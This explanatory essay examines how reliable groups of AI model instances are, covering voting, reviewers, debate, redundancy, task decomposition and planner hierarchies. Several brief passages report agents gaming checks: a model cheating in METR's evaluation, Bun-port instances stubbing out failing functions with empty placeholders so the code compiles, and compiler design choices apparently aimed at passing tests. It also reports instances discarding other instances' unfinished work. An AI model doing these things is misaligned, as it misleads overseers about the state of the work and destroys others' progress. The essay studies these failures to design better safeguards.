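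Different models also have different abilities, and the weaker ones can outvote the best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions and measured accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. Chen tested majority voting in all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier set. Even strong voters may add little. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of other models' answers, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

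Mixing works better when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three samples from the best model with three different models of similar accuracy, and the mixed group scored about 2.7 points higher on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 within the single model and 0.42 between the different ones. As a rough guide, N votes with correlation ρ are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes, a formula that Nitarach (2026) uses in *Model Capability Dominates*. At a correlation of 0.80, eight votes are worth about 1.2 independent ones. At 0.42, they are worth about 2.

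If a panel contains several closely related models, they can dominate the vote while contributing little more than one independent opinion. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes having each family of models vote internally, then counting one vote per family. According to its analysis, this helps when families differ in size and each family is right more than half the time, but has no benefit when all families are the same size.

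New prompts cost much less than new models, but they have done little to make errors independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming experiment, they made almost no difference to joint failures, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Nitarach tested different prompts on 50 olympiad-level math problems, with eight attempts per problem. With one standard prompt, voting solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Dividing the attempts equally among four strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, solved 38. Two less even mixtures solved 40 each, well within the normal variation between runs. Some of the alternative strategies were less accurate on their own, so any gain in variety came with a loss of accuracy.

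Voting also discarded some correct answers. In twenty attempts, the same model produced at least one correct answer for about 45 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than the eight-attempt vote solved. More variety would not recover those answers without a way to identify them.

Giving instances different contexts might help more than rewording a prompt, because they would start from different information. Anthropic expects such agents to vary more, which is plausible, but its experiments didn't establish how much this would reduce shared errors. Using different methods might also help, as Littlewood and Miller argued for human programmers. Ron and colleagues found that changing the programming language or the agent system was not enough, since an agent can write the same mistaken geometry in Pascal and in Rust. A program that calculates the answer in a different way would be a bigger change,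 if the task allows one. Discarding suspicious replies, as MAKER did, takes less effort but removes only some of the shared errors.

Where shared errors remain, a designer can at least choose a voting rule that accounts for them. Li and Hai used half of their test items to estimate the models' error rates and correlations, then chose how many approvals to require based on the relative severity of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. On the other half, this rule reduced the average loss by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of the improvement came from accounting for severity, and less than a fifth from modeling the correlations. The procedure needs test items with known answers that resemble the real work.

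### Human professionals share blind spots too

One reply is that people also learn from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes, yet human organizations work. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did make correlated errors, and geometry caused trouble for them as it later did for coding agents. Correlated errors alone therefore don't show that AI organizations must be less reliable than human ones.

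A panel of copies is more like one person answering repeatedly than a group of colleagues. Psychologists have found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Asking the person to reconsider from a different premise makes the second estimate more useful. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which even different language models gave much more similar responses to creative tasks than different people did.

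Human organizations also rely mainly on checks other than voting. A bank compares a clerk's total with records that somebody else kept for another purpose, rather than asking three clerks to add up the same column and accepting the majority's total. The comparison can expose a mistake even if every clerk would have made it. An AI organization can do this too, but adding more copies of the model won't provide the second set of records.

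Copies are easier to test and correct than people because they behave so similarly. A developer can measure their weaknesses on a sample of steps before the task begins, as MAKER's developers did, and can correct every copy at once by changing the model or prompt. But the sample may miss a mistake on a rare kind of step, which then first appears during the task, when all the copies make it.

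## Reviewers, tests and other cross-checks

A checker, such as a bank comparing two sets of records, starts from an existing answer and looks for errors in it, whereas a voter produces its own answer. If the only way to judge the answer is to repeat the step, the checker is in effect a second voter and may make the same errors as the first. Checking adds something new only when errors are easier to recognize than to avoid. For example, finding the factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors to check them. Finding the flaw in a business strategy, however, may take as much skill as writing a better one.

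### What a check removes

Suppose a worker gets a fraction p of its steps wrong. A checker detects a fraction d of those errors, and the worker corrects every error that the checker reports. The remaining error rate is

p(1 − d).

If the worker errs on 1% of steps and the checker detects 90% of the errors, 0.1% of steps are still wrong, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to 37%. A checker that detects 97% of errors does about as well as a majority vote among three independent copies. One that detects 99% raises the chance of success to 90%.

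A reviewer's detection rate should be measured on the mistakes that the worker it checks actually makes. A reviewer might catch 90% of the errors in a test set but far fewer of those made by a copy of itself, because both tend to fail at the same steps. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. If the first reviewer leaves an error rate of 0.1%, a second that independently catches 90% of errors would cut it to 0.01%. If the second misses exactly the errors that the first missed, the rate stays at 0.1%, however many such reviewers are added. A test or a reference program is more likely to catch shared mistakes. GCC, an established compiler, could do this for the instances that wrote Anthropic's C compiler.

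Checkers also reject correct work. Suppose the reviewer that catches 90% of errors also objects to 5% of correct steps. In 1,000 steps with 10 errors, it rightly rejects 9 steps and wrongly rejects about 50, so roughly 85% of its objections are mistaken. If the worker simply redoes each rejected step, this adds about 6% to the work. The harm is greater if the worker accepts every objection and changes answers that were right. If it spoils more than about 18% of the wrongly rejected steps, the check adds more errors than it removes.

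### Should one approval be enough?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only the projects that the first has approved, so each project needs two approvals. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, so one approval is enough. If each reviewer independently approves a certain kind of project with probability a, the hierarchy approves it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability a(2 − a).

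The table applies their model to a worker that gets 1% of its steps wrong. Each reviewer passes 90% of correct steps and 20% of faulty ones. After a rejection, the worker starts the step over, again with a 1% chance of error.

| Approval needed | Correct work passed | Faulty work passed | Errors in accepted work | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0.004% | 1 |
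| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 0.22% | 11% | 1.12 |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 4% | 0.05% | 61% | 1.25 |
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 36% | 0.37% | 3% | 1.02 |

The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which happens on 18% of correct steps and 32% of faulty ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice depends on whether disputed work is worth accepting on average. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, one approval should be enough when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. These reviewers reject 10% of correct steps and accept 20% of faulty ones, so both should have to approve.

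When 99% of the work is correct, however, a disputed step is about 56 times as likely to be right as wrong. Accepting it makes sense unless a missed error does more harm than 56 unnecessary retries. A missed error usually does that much harm in a chain of 1,000 dependent steps, because it ruins the whole task. Requiring only a single approval could be the better rule in a search for promising research ideas, where overlooking a good idea may be worse than examining a bad one.

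These figures apply when reviewers are equally strict in both arrangements. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, they found that reviewers should be stricter if one approval is enough. If two approvals are necessary, each reviewer can be more lenient, because the other one also examines the work. Part of the benefit of a second reviewer then comes from rejecting good work less often, so the share of errors the second reviewer removes may be smaller than the share in the table. Extra reviewers also cost money. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weighed this cost against the benefit of more thorough evaluation to find the best number of reviewers.

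### Many attempts and one verifier

An agent that usually fails can still be useful if something reliably picks out its successes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of issues from real software projects with tests that determine whether a fix works. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

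If every issue had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved. Repetition therefore reached the same kind of limit as voting does on steps that are hard for every copy. Unlike voting, it could succeed with only one correct fix in 250 attempts, because the tests could identify that fix.

The model is now long out of date, but the need for a good verifier remains. Suppose each attempt is right with probability s, and the verifier passes a right answer with probability g and a wrong one with probability b. If the agent keeps trying until an answer passes, the accepted answer is right with probability

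sg/(sg + (1 − s)b).

More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes the verifier, but they don make that answer more likely to be right. If the agent gets a step right 1% of the time, a verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones will end up accepting a wrong answer 96% of the time. For the accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 1,000. A program that checks formal proofs can meet that standard, but a language model reading an argument may not, and it would need to be most accurate on the steps that agents find hardest.

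Without such a verifier, correct answers can go unused, as some did in Nitarach's olympiad experiment. Other agents can act as the verifier. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, this process identified 266 vulnerabilities. That count depends on the arbiter's judgment, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the arbiter.

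### Does debate work better than voting?

In multi-agent debate, several instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. A vote on the final answers determines the group's answer. The exchange is meant to let sound arguments persuade the instances that were wrong.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five agents with a simple vote on the agents' first answers, using seven question sets ranging from arithmetic to medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single agent averaged 72% correct, the best form of debate 74%, and the simple vote 77%. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Longer debates did worse on average than two-round ones in most arrangements.

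The vote also used much less compute. It needed only five answers, while five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce 15 and also have to read each other's answers. With as much compute as the debate, the vote could have used about 15 independent answers, which would probably have improved its results further.

The difference was less general than the averages suggest. Much of Qwen's gap came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods were nearly equal. Debate did slightly better on some subjects, including medicine. Assigning the agents different roles there, such as doctor and psychologist, widened its lead to about 2 points. With Llama, the vote stayed about 2 points ahead even without the arithmetic questions.

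To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds a ball of the matching color for each one. If 60% of the balls in every urn stand for the right answer, then on average 60% of the new balls will too. A particular debate may raise or lower that share, but the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents likewise changed little from round to round. Debate can also make the agents' answers more alike, so the final vote draws on less independent evidence.

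A supporter of debate could object that this model leaves out the reason for debating, because its agents count answers but never judge the arguments behind them. If agents could recognize a good argument, right answers would attract more support than wrong ones, and the expected share would rise.

Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea. They used the answer key to keep agents from changing their minds once they had given the right answer. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, so debate can help considerably when something protects right answers. When the researchers instead told agents to keep any answer that matched the majority's, accuracy improved to about 76% at best, no better than voting without a debate.

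These were small models answering short questions. Debate and voting gave nearly the same results on two sets of questions with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but today's strongest models may be better at judging arguments. In earlier work that Choi and colleagues cite, debating agents often settled on the majority's view even when it was a common misconception.

### Scattered facts and a lying source

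Agents have a clearer reason to confer when each knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, which psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts they all shared favored the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have settled the choice in favor of the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

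Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. When one agent received all the facts and decided alone, it was right nearly every time. The models could weigh the evidence, but most of the groups failed to pool it. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members withhold their own information or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

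Even the Mythos 5 groups were about 15 percentage points less accurate than a single well-informed agent, which is a reason to be cautious about dividing information among reviewers. The task was designed to mislead, and facts in ordinary work are usually arranged more helpfully. Still, if all the relevant facts fit into one context, it is probably safer to put them there.

Agents that trusted their colleagues more would have done better on this task, but trust can also be a weakness. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each describing part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually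 contradict an honest report.

Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 62%. Like the bank's second set of records, the overlapping reports let the listener detect a false statement without already knowing the truth, but the listener still had to compare the reports and remember which scout had been wrong. An AI organization could have the same problem with an honest worker whose reports are often mistaken.

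Anthropic points out that making agents more skeptical would help against the liar but hurt in the hidden-profile task, where the group has to believe a lone member with decisive information. Reviewers face a similar tradeoff in deciding how strict to be. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish strictness from the ability to tell good work from bad, and only improving that ability reduces both the bad work accepted and the good work rejected. Mythos 5's good results in both experiments suggest that models can improve in this way.

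### When more checkers make things worse

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. His *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways adding people to protect a system can make it less safe.

One way redundancy can backfire is common-mode error, or common-cause failure, which an added component can itself cause. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of aircraft engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights and a plane can fly on any one engine. A plane with one engine then crashes on 1% of flights, a plane with two on 0.8%, and a plane with three on 1.2%. Adding guards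 can also backfire, because a new recruit might be working for the attackers.

This applies to AI instances at least as much as to people. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and an extra instance can do damage if it has the power to change things. A reviewer that can edit files may break correct code, which it could not do if it could only approve or reject the code. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) argued that a larger guard force can also limit the harm one traitor does, because it has enough people to require two of them to be present for critical tasks. An AI organization could likewise require two instances to approve any dangerous action, although this would offer little protection if both made the same mistake.

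Sagan also describes shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to catch what they miss. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Switches had apparently been installed upside down, and more than 100 reviewers had missed the mistake. Norman has no direct evidence that the reviewers relied on one another, and they may instead have shared a blind spot.

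The harm from shirking depends heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed the rule so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. Bunn says there were no public data to show which curve was closer to reality.

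Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a security force and found that shirking alone wasted guards but did not make the site less secure. However, the model assumed that a guard's effectiveness never fell below 55%, which rules out the collapse in Sagan's example. Shirking did make common-mode errors worse in the simulation, because managers responded to the lost effectiveness by hiring more guards, which gave attackers more chances to infiltrate the force.

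Whether AI instances would shirk may depend on whether they know about other reviewers. Sagan observes that machine parts are usually unaware of each other, while people in an organization know who else is on duty. An instance may know about other reviewers if its context mentions them, but a developer can leave that information out, which would be hard to do with human colleagues. Even an instance that isn't shirking might become more lenient if it knows about a second reviewer, since Sah and Stiglitz found that leniency can be the best policy in that situation.

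Developers can measure this directly by planting known errors in some work, telling only half of the reviewers that another reviewer will also check it, and comparing the detection rates. Bunn proposed collecting similar data from exercises in which mock attackers test a guard force. Tests on AI reviewers would be much easier to repeat, and the reviewers need not know they are being tested.

The remaining danger is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the safeguards. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after two rubber seals in a rocket joint failed in the cold. Managers at the company that built the rocket had at first supported postponing the launch. According to Sagan, they changed their minds after an official reminded them that the joint had a second seal in case the first failed. They did not consider that the cold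 could affect both.

This can happen even if AI instances have no human weaknesses, because the people in charge of them can overcompensate. If a new check cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, a manager may decide to assign tasks of 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. The chance of success then stays at about 0.004%, and a failure may do more damage because the task is larger. Ghaffarzadegan found a similar pattern in his simulation, where overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but managers kept adding risky facilities until the system had no safety margin left.

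Norman adds another danger, which he calls the dedicated worker problem. When security measures get in the way of a job, the most committed employees find ways around them, such as propping open a locked door. Agents can do something similar when a test keeps them from finishing a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's evaluation. A check that agents can bypass this way may detect most honest mistakes but very little cheating.

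## Which work can be divided among instances

Reviewers and tests need finished work to examine, so they help most with tasks that break into pieces someone can finish and check one at a time. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, used a story about two watchmakers to show how much dividing work this way matters.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. He joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

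If p is the chance of an interruption at each part, completing an assembly of n parts takes an average of

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p

placements, including the ones lost to interruptions. With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, counting the watch itself. Each takes about 10.6 placements, so he needs about 1,170 in total and works roughly 2,000 times faster than Tempus.

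Simon's own ratio was about 4,000. He multiplied the number of attempts by the work lost in an interrupted one, which he put at 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. This is accurate for Tempus, because almost all his attempts are interrupted. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use ten parts each, and Simon counted only five for these too. His method gives Hora about 610 placements per watch, although a watch requires 1,110 even without interruptions.

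Interruptions are easier to deal with than mistakes, because the watchmaker notices them immediately. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of going in wrongly without anyone noticing, and one such error ruins the watch. About 0.004% of Tempus's watches would work. Hora would do worse, at 0.0014%, because joining subassemblies adds 110 steps. If he inspected every subassembly and rebuilt any he found faulty, but missed one in ten of the faulty ones, about 31% of his watches would work. Dividing a long task therefore makes it more reliable only if there is a way to tell whether each piece is sound, and if later work leaves the sound pieces intact.

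Simon made a similar point about solving problems. A thief trying to open a safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial by trial and error needs an average of 50 billion billion attempts. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. The thief can then solve each dial separately, because the click shows when to move on to the next one.

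### Near-decomposability

Few tasks divide as cleanly as opening a faulty safe whose dials each click at the correct setting, so that each dial can be solved separately. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

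His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon become about equally warm, but the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

A software project is nearly decomposable if a programmer working on one part needs only a short description of the others. Such a project would suit AI instances well, because a large project doesn't fit into one context. Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature because complex systems evolve much faster when they have stable intermediate forms. This is no reason to expect every task that people want done to be nearly decomposable.

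### Sixteen instances write a compiler

In a project that Anthropic published in February 2026, sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they needed two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 to produce 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

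No manager assigned the work. An instance claimed a task by putting a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two instances tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. An instance that finished its task merged its code changes with everyone else's and removed the file. A new session then started with an empty context, so the instances had to keep notes on their progress for later sessions.

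At first the work was easy to divide because the compiler had to pass many separate tests, and each instance could choose one that was still failing. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each instance tried to compile a different open-source program.

The 16 instances got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one giant task, so they all ran into the same bug. Each instance fixed it and they overwrote one another's changes, so using 16 instances was no better than using one.

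Carlini solved this by using GCC, the established compiler, as a reference. Each instance compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the instance could switch some of them back to GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. Halving the selection each time would isolate one bad file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Because the instances had different selections, they could find and fix different bugs.

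GCC thus worked like the clicks of Simon's safe, because it let an instance tell that its own files were right while others were still wrong. However, the files were not quite independent. Some pairs worked separately but failed together, and finding them took an additional search.

Carlini found this way to divide the work. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the instances' environment, and that the tests must be nearly perfect or the instances will solve the wrong problem. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who stressed how often a human engineer had to redesign the tests and work around blockages. Another critic pointed out that the model had learned from existing compilers.

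The finished compiler had serious limitations. It could not generate the compact 16-bit code that x86 machines need early in booting, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. Its code was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded. New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before, so finished parts of the compiler were not stable in the way Hora's subassemblies were.

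Passing the tests also didn't make the compiler correct. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to compile C programs in general. He doubted the compiler would work well on code unlike its tests.

Random testing gave him some support at first. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group develops compiler-testing tools, cites early results in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr then collected failures and had OpenAI's Codex fix them. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 programs from each tool. The design was evidently more general than the early failures suggested, at least for the part of C that these tools cover. Regehr still thinks that people who work on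 production compilers would not find the compiler useful even as a prototype.

### A search that hardly needs coordination

Some work can be divided into parts that barely interact. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, an agent that missed a vulnerability did not spoil any other agent's work. Anthropic compared the 45 coordinating agents with independent agents that each searched an assigned section of the code, with both groups running on Mythos Preview.

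| Search | Vulnerabilities found | Tokens used | Found per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents, everywhere | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 5 |
| Independent agents, core directories only | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents seem about three times as productive per token, but they could search anywhere, while Anthropic confined the independent agents to the core directories. Roughly half of what the coordinating agents found lay outside those directories. When Anthropic counted only the core directories, it considered the two methods comparable. Some of the remaining difference may be chance, because the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities.

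The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many in total. They used four times as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of about four, and searched a wider area, which accounts for another factor of two. Independent agents could have had the same budget and search area. Coordination may have helped the group decide where to look, but the group still missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found.

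Anthropic expects coordinated groups to gain an advantage as agents specialize. For now, the experiment mainly shows higher throughput, not greater reliability on steps that depend on earlier ones.

### Conflicting decisions

When the parts do have to fit together, separate agents can each do reasonable work and still produce a poor whole. Yan (2025) made this objection in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, on behalf of Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin. His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigned the background misunderstands its instructions and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario. Another agent makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine them.

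Giving both agents the full history of the task would make misunderstandings less likely. But the bird and the background could still clash in style, because neither agent can see what the other is doing. Yan argued that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. He recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to condense its history if the task is very long.

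A large project can contain many such decisions. If two instances must agree on 20 unstated choices and match on each with 90% probability, they match on all 20 only 12% of the time. At 99% per choice, the figure rises to 82%. The similarity between copies of one model weakens voting, but it may help when parts have to match. That similarity isn't enough to rely on, though. Even in the experiment where 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, two agents picked at random would both have chosen that name only 35% of the time.

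A safer approach is to make the shared decisions before dividing the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project that did this. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in the language Zig but had persistent trouble with memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would reject. Instances of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

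Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, was the only engineer supervising the port. He used about 50 workflows, which were automated loops that gave tasks to some instances and had others review the results. Up to 64 instances of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ran at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Instances also went through every field in the program's data structures and recorded how the Rust version should manage its memory. Reviewers checked these proposals, and Sumner tried the whole procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. An instance translating one file could therefore look up decisions that affected the others. It also had the original file, which specified in detail what the new one should do.

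The instances still got in each other's way. About two minutes into the full run, some began using version-control commands that set aside or discarded other instances' unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands and divided the instances among four separate copies of the code. When he later asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He stopped this by telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

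The remaining work was easier to divide because the compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which the workflows grouped by section of the code and shared out among the instances. The instances then worked through failing tests. Bun's existing test suite, which had more than a million individual checks, could test both the Zig and Rust versions because it was written in TypeScript.

The new version passed the whole test suite before Sumner adopted it. By Bun's own count, the work cost about $165,000 at list prices and introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Line-by-line translation makes such mistakes likely, and a million checks had not caught these.

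### What Cognition changed its mind about

In *Multi-Agents*, published ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) withdrew part of his advice. He still thinks groups of agents that write in parallel are fragile because their decisions conflict, and he says most such designs have seen little real use. But Cognition now has success using extra agents to advise or criticize while a single agent makes the changes.

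One of these is a reviewer for Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of which are severe. Yan reports that it works best without the coding agent's context, which departs from his earlier advice to share everything. Models tend to become less capable as their contexts grow, so a reviewer with a short context may notice more. It can also question assumptions that the coding agent accepted from the user. The coding agent uses its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which objections to act on. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the share of bugs the reviewer misses.

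Cognition also let a cheaper model send questions to a stronger one. This worked poorly when the cheaper model was much weaker, because it was bad at recognizing when it needed help and at writing useful questions. Yan says the arrangement did improve results on the hardest problems when both models were strong.

For larger jobs, such as a change that affects a dozen services, a manager agent divides the work among child agents. This only loosely fits the idea of a single writer, since several children may be writing at once. According to Yan, making it work took more effort than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly specific instructions about code they didn't know well, and agents did not share discoveries that affected one another's work unless the developers arranged for it.

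Bun's port, completed a month after this post, shows that dozens of parallel writers can succeed when an existing program has already settled most of the decisions. Yan had noted that large demonstrations, such as the C compiler and the web browser that agents built at the software company Cursor, have a simple, verifiable criterion of success, which most real software lacks.

### Negotiations and new companies

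Work outside software may lack that criterion and also involve irreversible steps. In a business negotiation, for example, instances could divide up much of the preparation by researching the other company, comparing earlier contracts and drafting alternative clauses in parallel. Like Cognition's advisers, they would contribute information without committing the group to anything.

Making an offer in a negotiation commits the group. The other side will remember a bad offer, and the group can't undo it by reverting to an earlier version. The watchmaker Hora gains so much from his subassemblies because he can always rebuild one. If a single serious mistake ends the talks, dividing the steps among more instances does not in itself make success more likely, and the organization has to catch mistakes before the other side sees them.

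Dividing the talks by issue can also produce a worse deal. Suppose the buyer values getting its way on delivery at 10 points and on price at 4, while the seller values price at 10 and delivery at 4. If separate instances negotiate the two issues and compromise halfway on each, both sides get 7 points. A single negotiator could concede on price in return for fast delivery, and both sides would get 10. The instances could coordinate to make this trade, but then they would no longer be working on separate tasks.

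Founding a company offers more stable subassemblies. A registration, a signed lease or a working prototype stays in place while the founders work on something else, and somebody can check that it is complete. It is much harder to check whether people will want the product. Sales figures may take months to arrive, and they reflect the product, its price and the timing together. If sales are poor, the founders don't know which of these to change.

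Simon remarked that Alexander the Great could build an empire by combining large states that already existed, but had more trouble on frontiers where there were none. Similarly, a founder can buy accounting software or hire a payment company, but the new part of the business has no ready-made pieces and may have no ready-made test. As Lattner writes of software design, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." Anthropic's groups of agents produced poor results even on a fantasy game, however the researchers organized them.

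Instances could play the customers or the opposing negotiator in a rehearsal. This would catch some mistakes before they mattered, but a simulated customer may share the misconceptions of the instances that designed the product.

The software projects can't show whether an organization of instances would manage work like this. The compiler and the port each had a detailed target, automatic tests the instances could run repeatedly, and a record of changes that let them undo mistakes. A person was also available to reorganize the work when the original division failed. Losing any one of these might have stopped either project.

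Even for software, the two projects provide little evidence about reliability. Each is a single success, and a method that works one time in ten will occasionally succeed. Neither Carlini nor Sumner tested a single instance with the same budget, so the benefit of using many instances, apart from speed, is unknown. Simulated negotiations could provide better evidence, because researchers could repeat them hundreds of times against the same opponent, forbid players to retract offers, and give a single agent as many tokens as the group.

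## Hierarchies of planners and workers

Carlini and Sumner stepped in themselves when their instances got in each other's way. In a hierarchy, the planner settles conflicts between workers, as well as dividing the work and setting priorities. This also saves context, because the planner can ignore the detailed code and each worker can ignore everything except its own part. The planner's duties matter more than its title; in one experiment, a prompt that made an instance the "CEO" of its group made little difference.

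Economists have long studied the same arrangement in firms. Oliver Williamson's work helps explain what a hierarchy loses, and Luis Garicano's what it gains.

### What gets lost between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, gave a reason why firms can't keep growing. Each level of management carries out only part of what the level above intended, and the losses multiply. He called this control loss. If a fraction a of the intentions survives each handover, the fraction that survives m handovers is

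a^m.

At 90% per handover, 59% survives five.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote the experiments Williamson relied on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, each working from the previous copy, it had become a recognizable cat. Nobody in such a chain has to be lazy or disloyal. Williamson expected control loss even when everyone shares the same goals, and he expected it in reports going up as well as in orders going down.

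A firm can tolerate some control loss. If every manager has ten subordinates and each handover loses 10% of the useful output, adding a level still multiplies the workforce by ten and the useful output by nine. Control loss matters more when a task has to be entirely correct. If a plan has 20 essential requirements and each has a 99% chance of surviving a handover, the chance that all 20 survive three handovers is about 55%.

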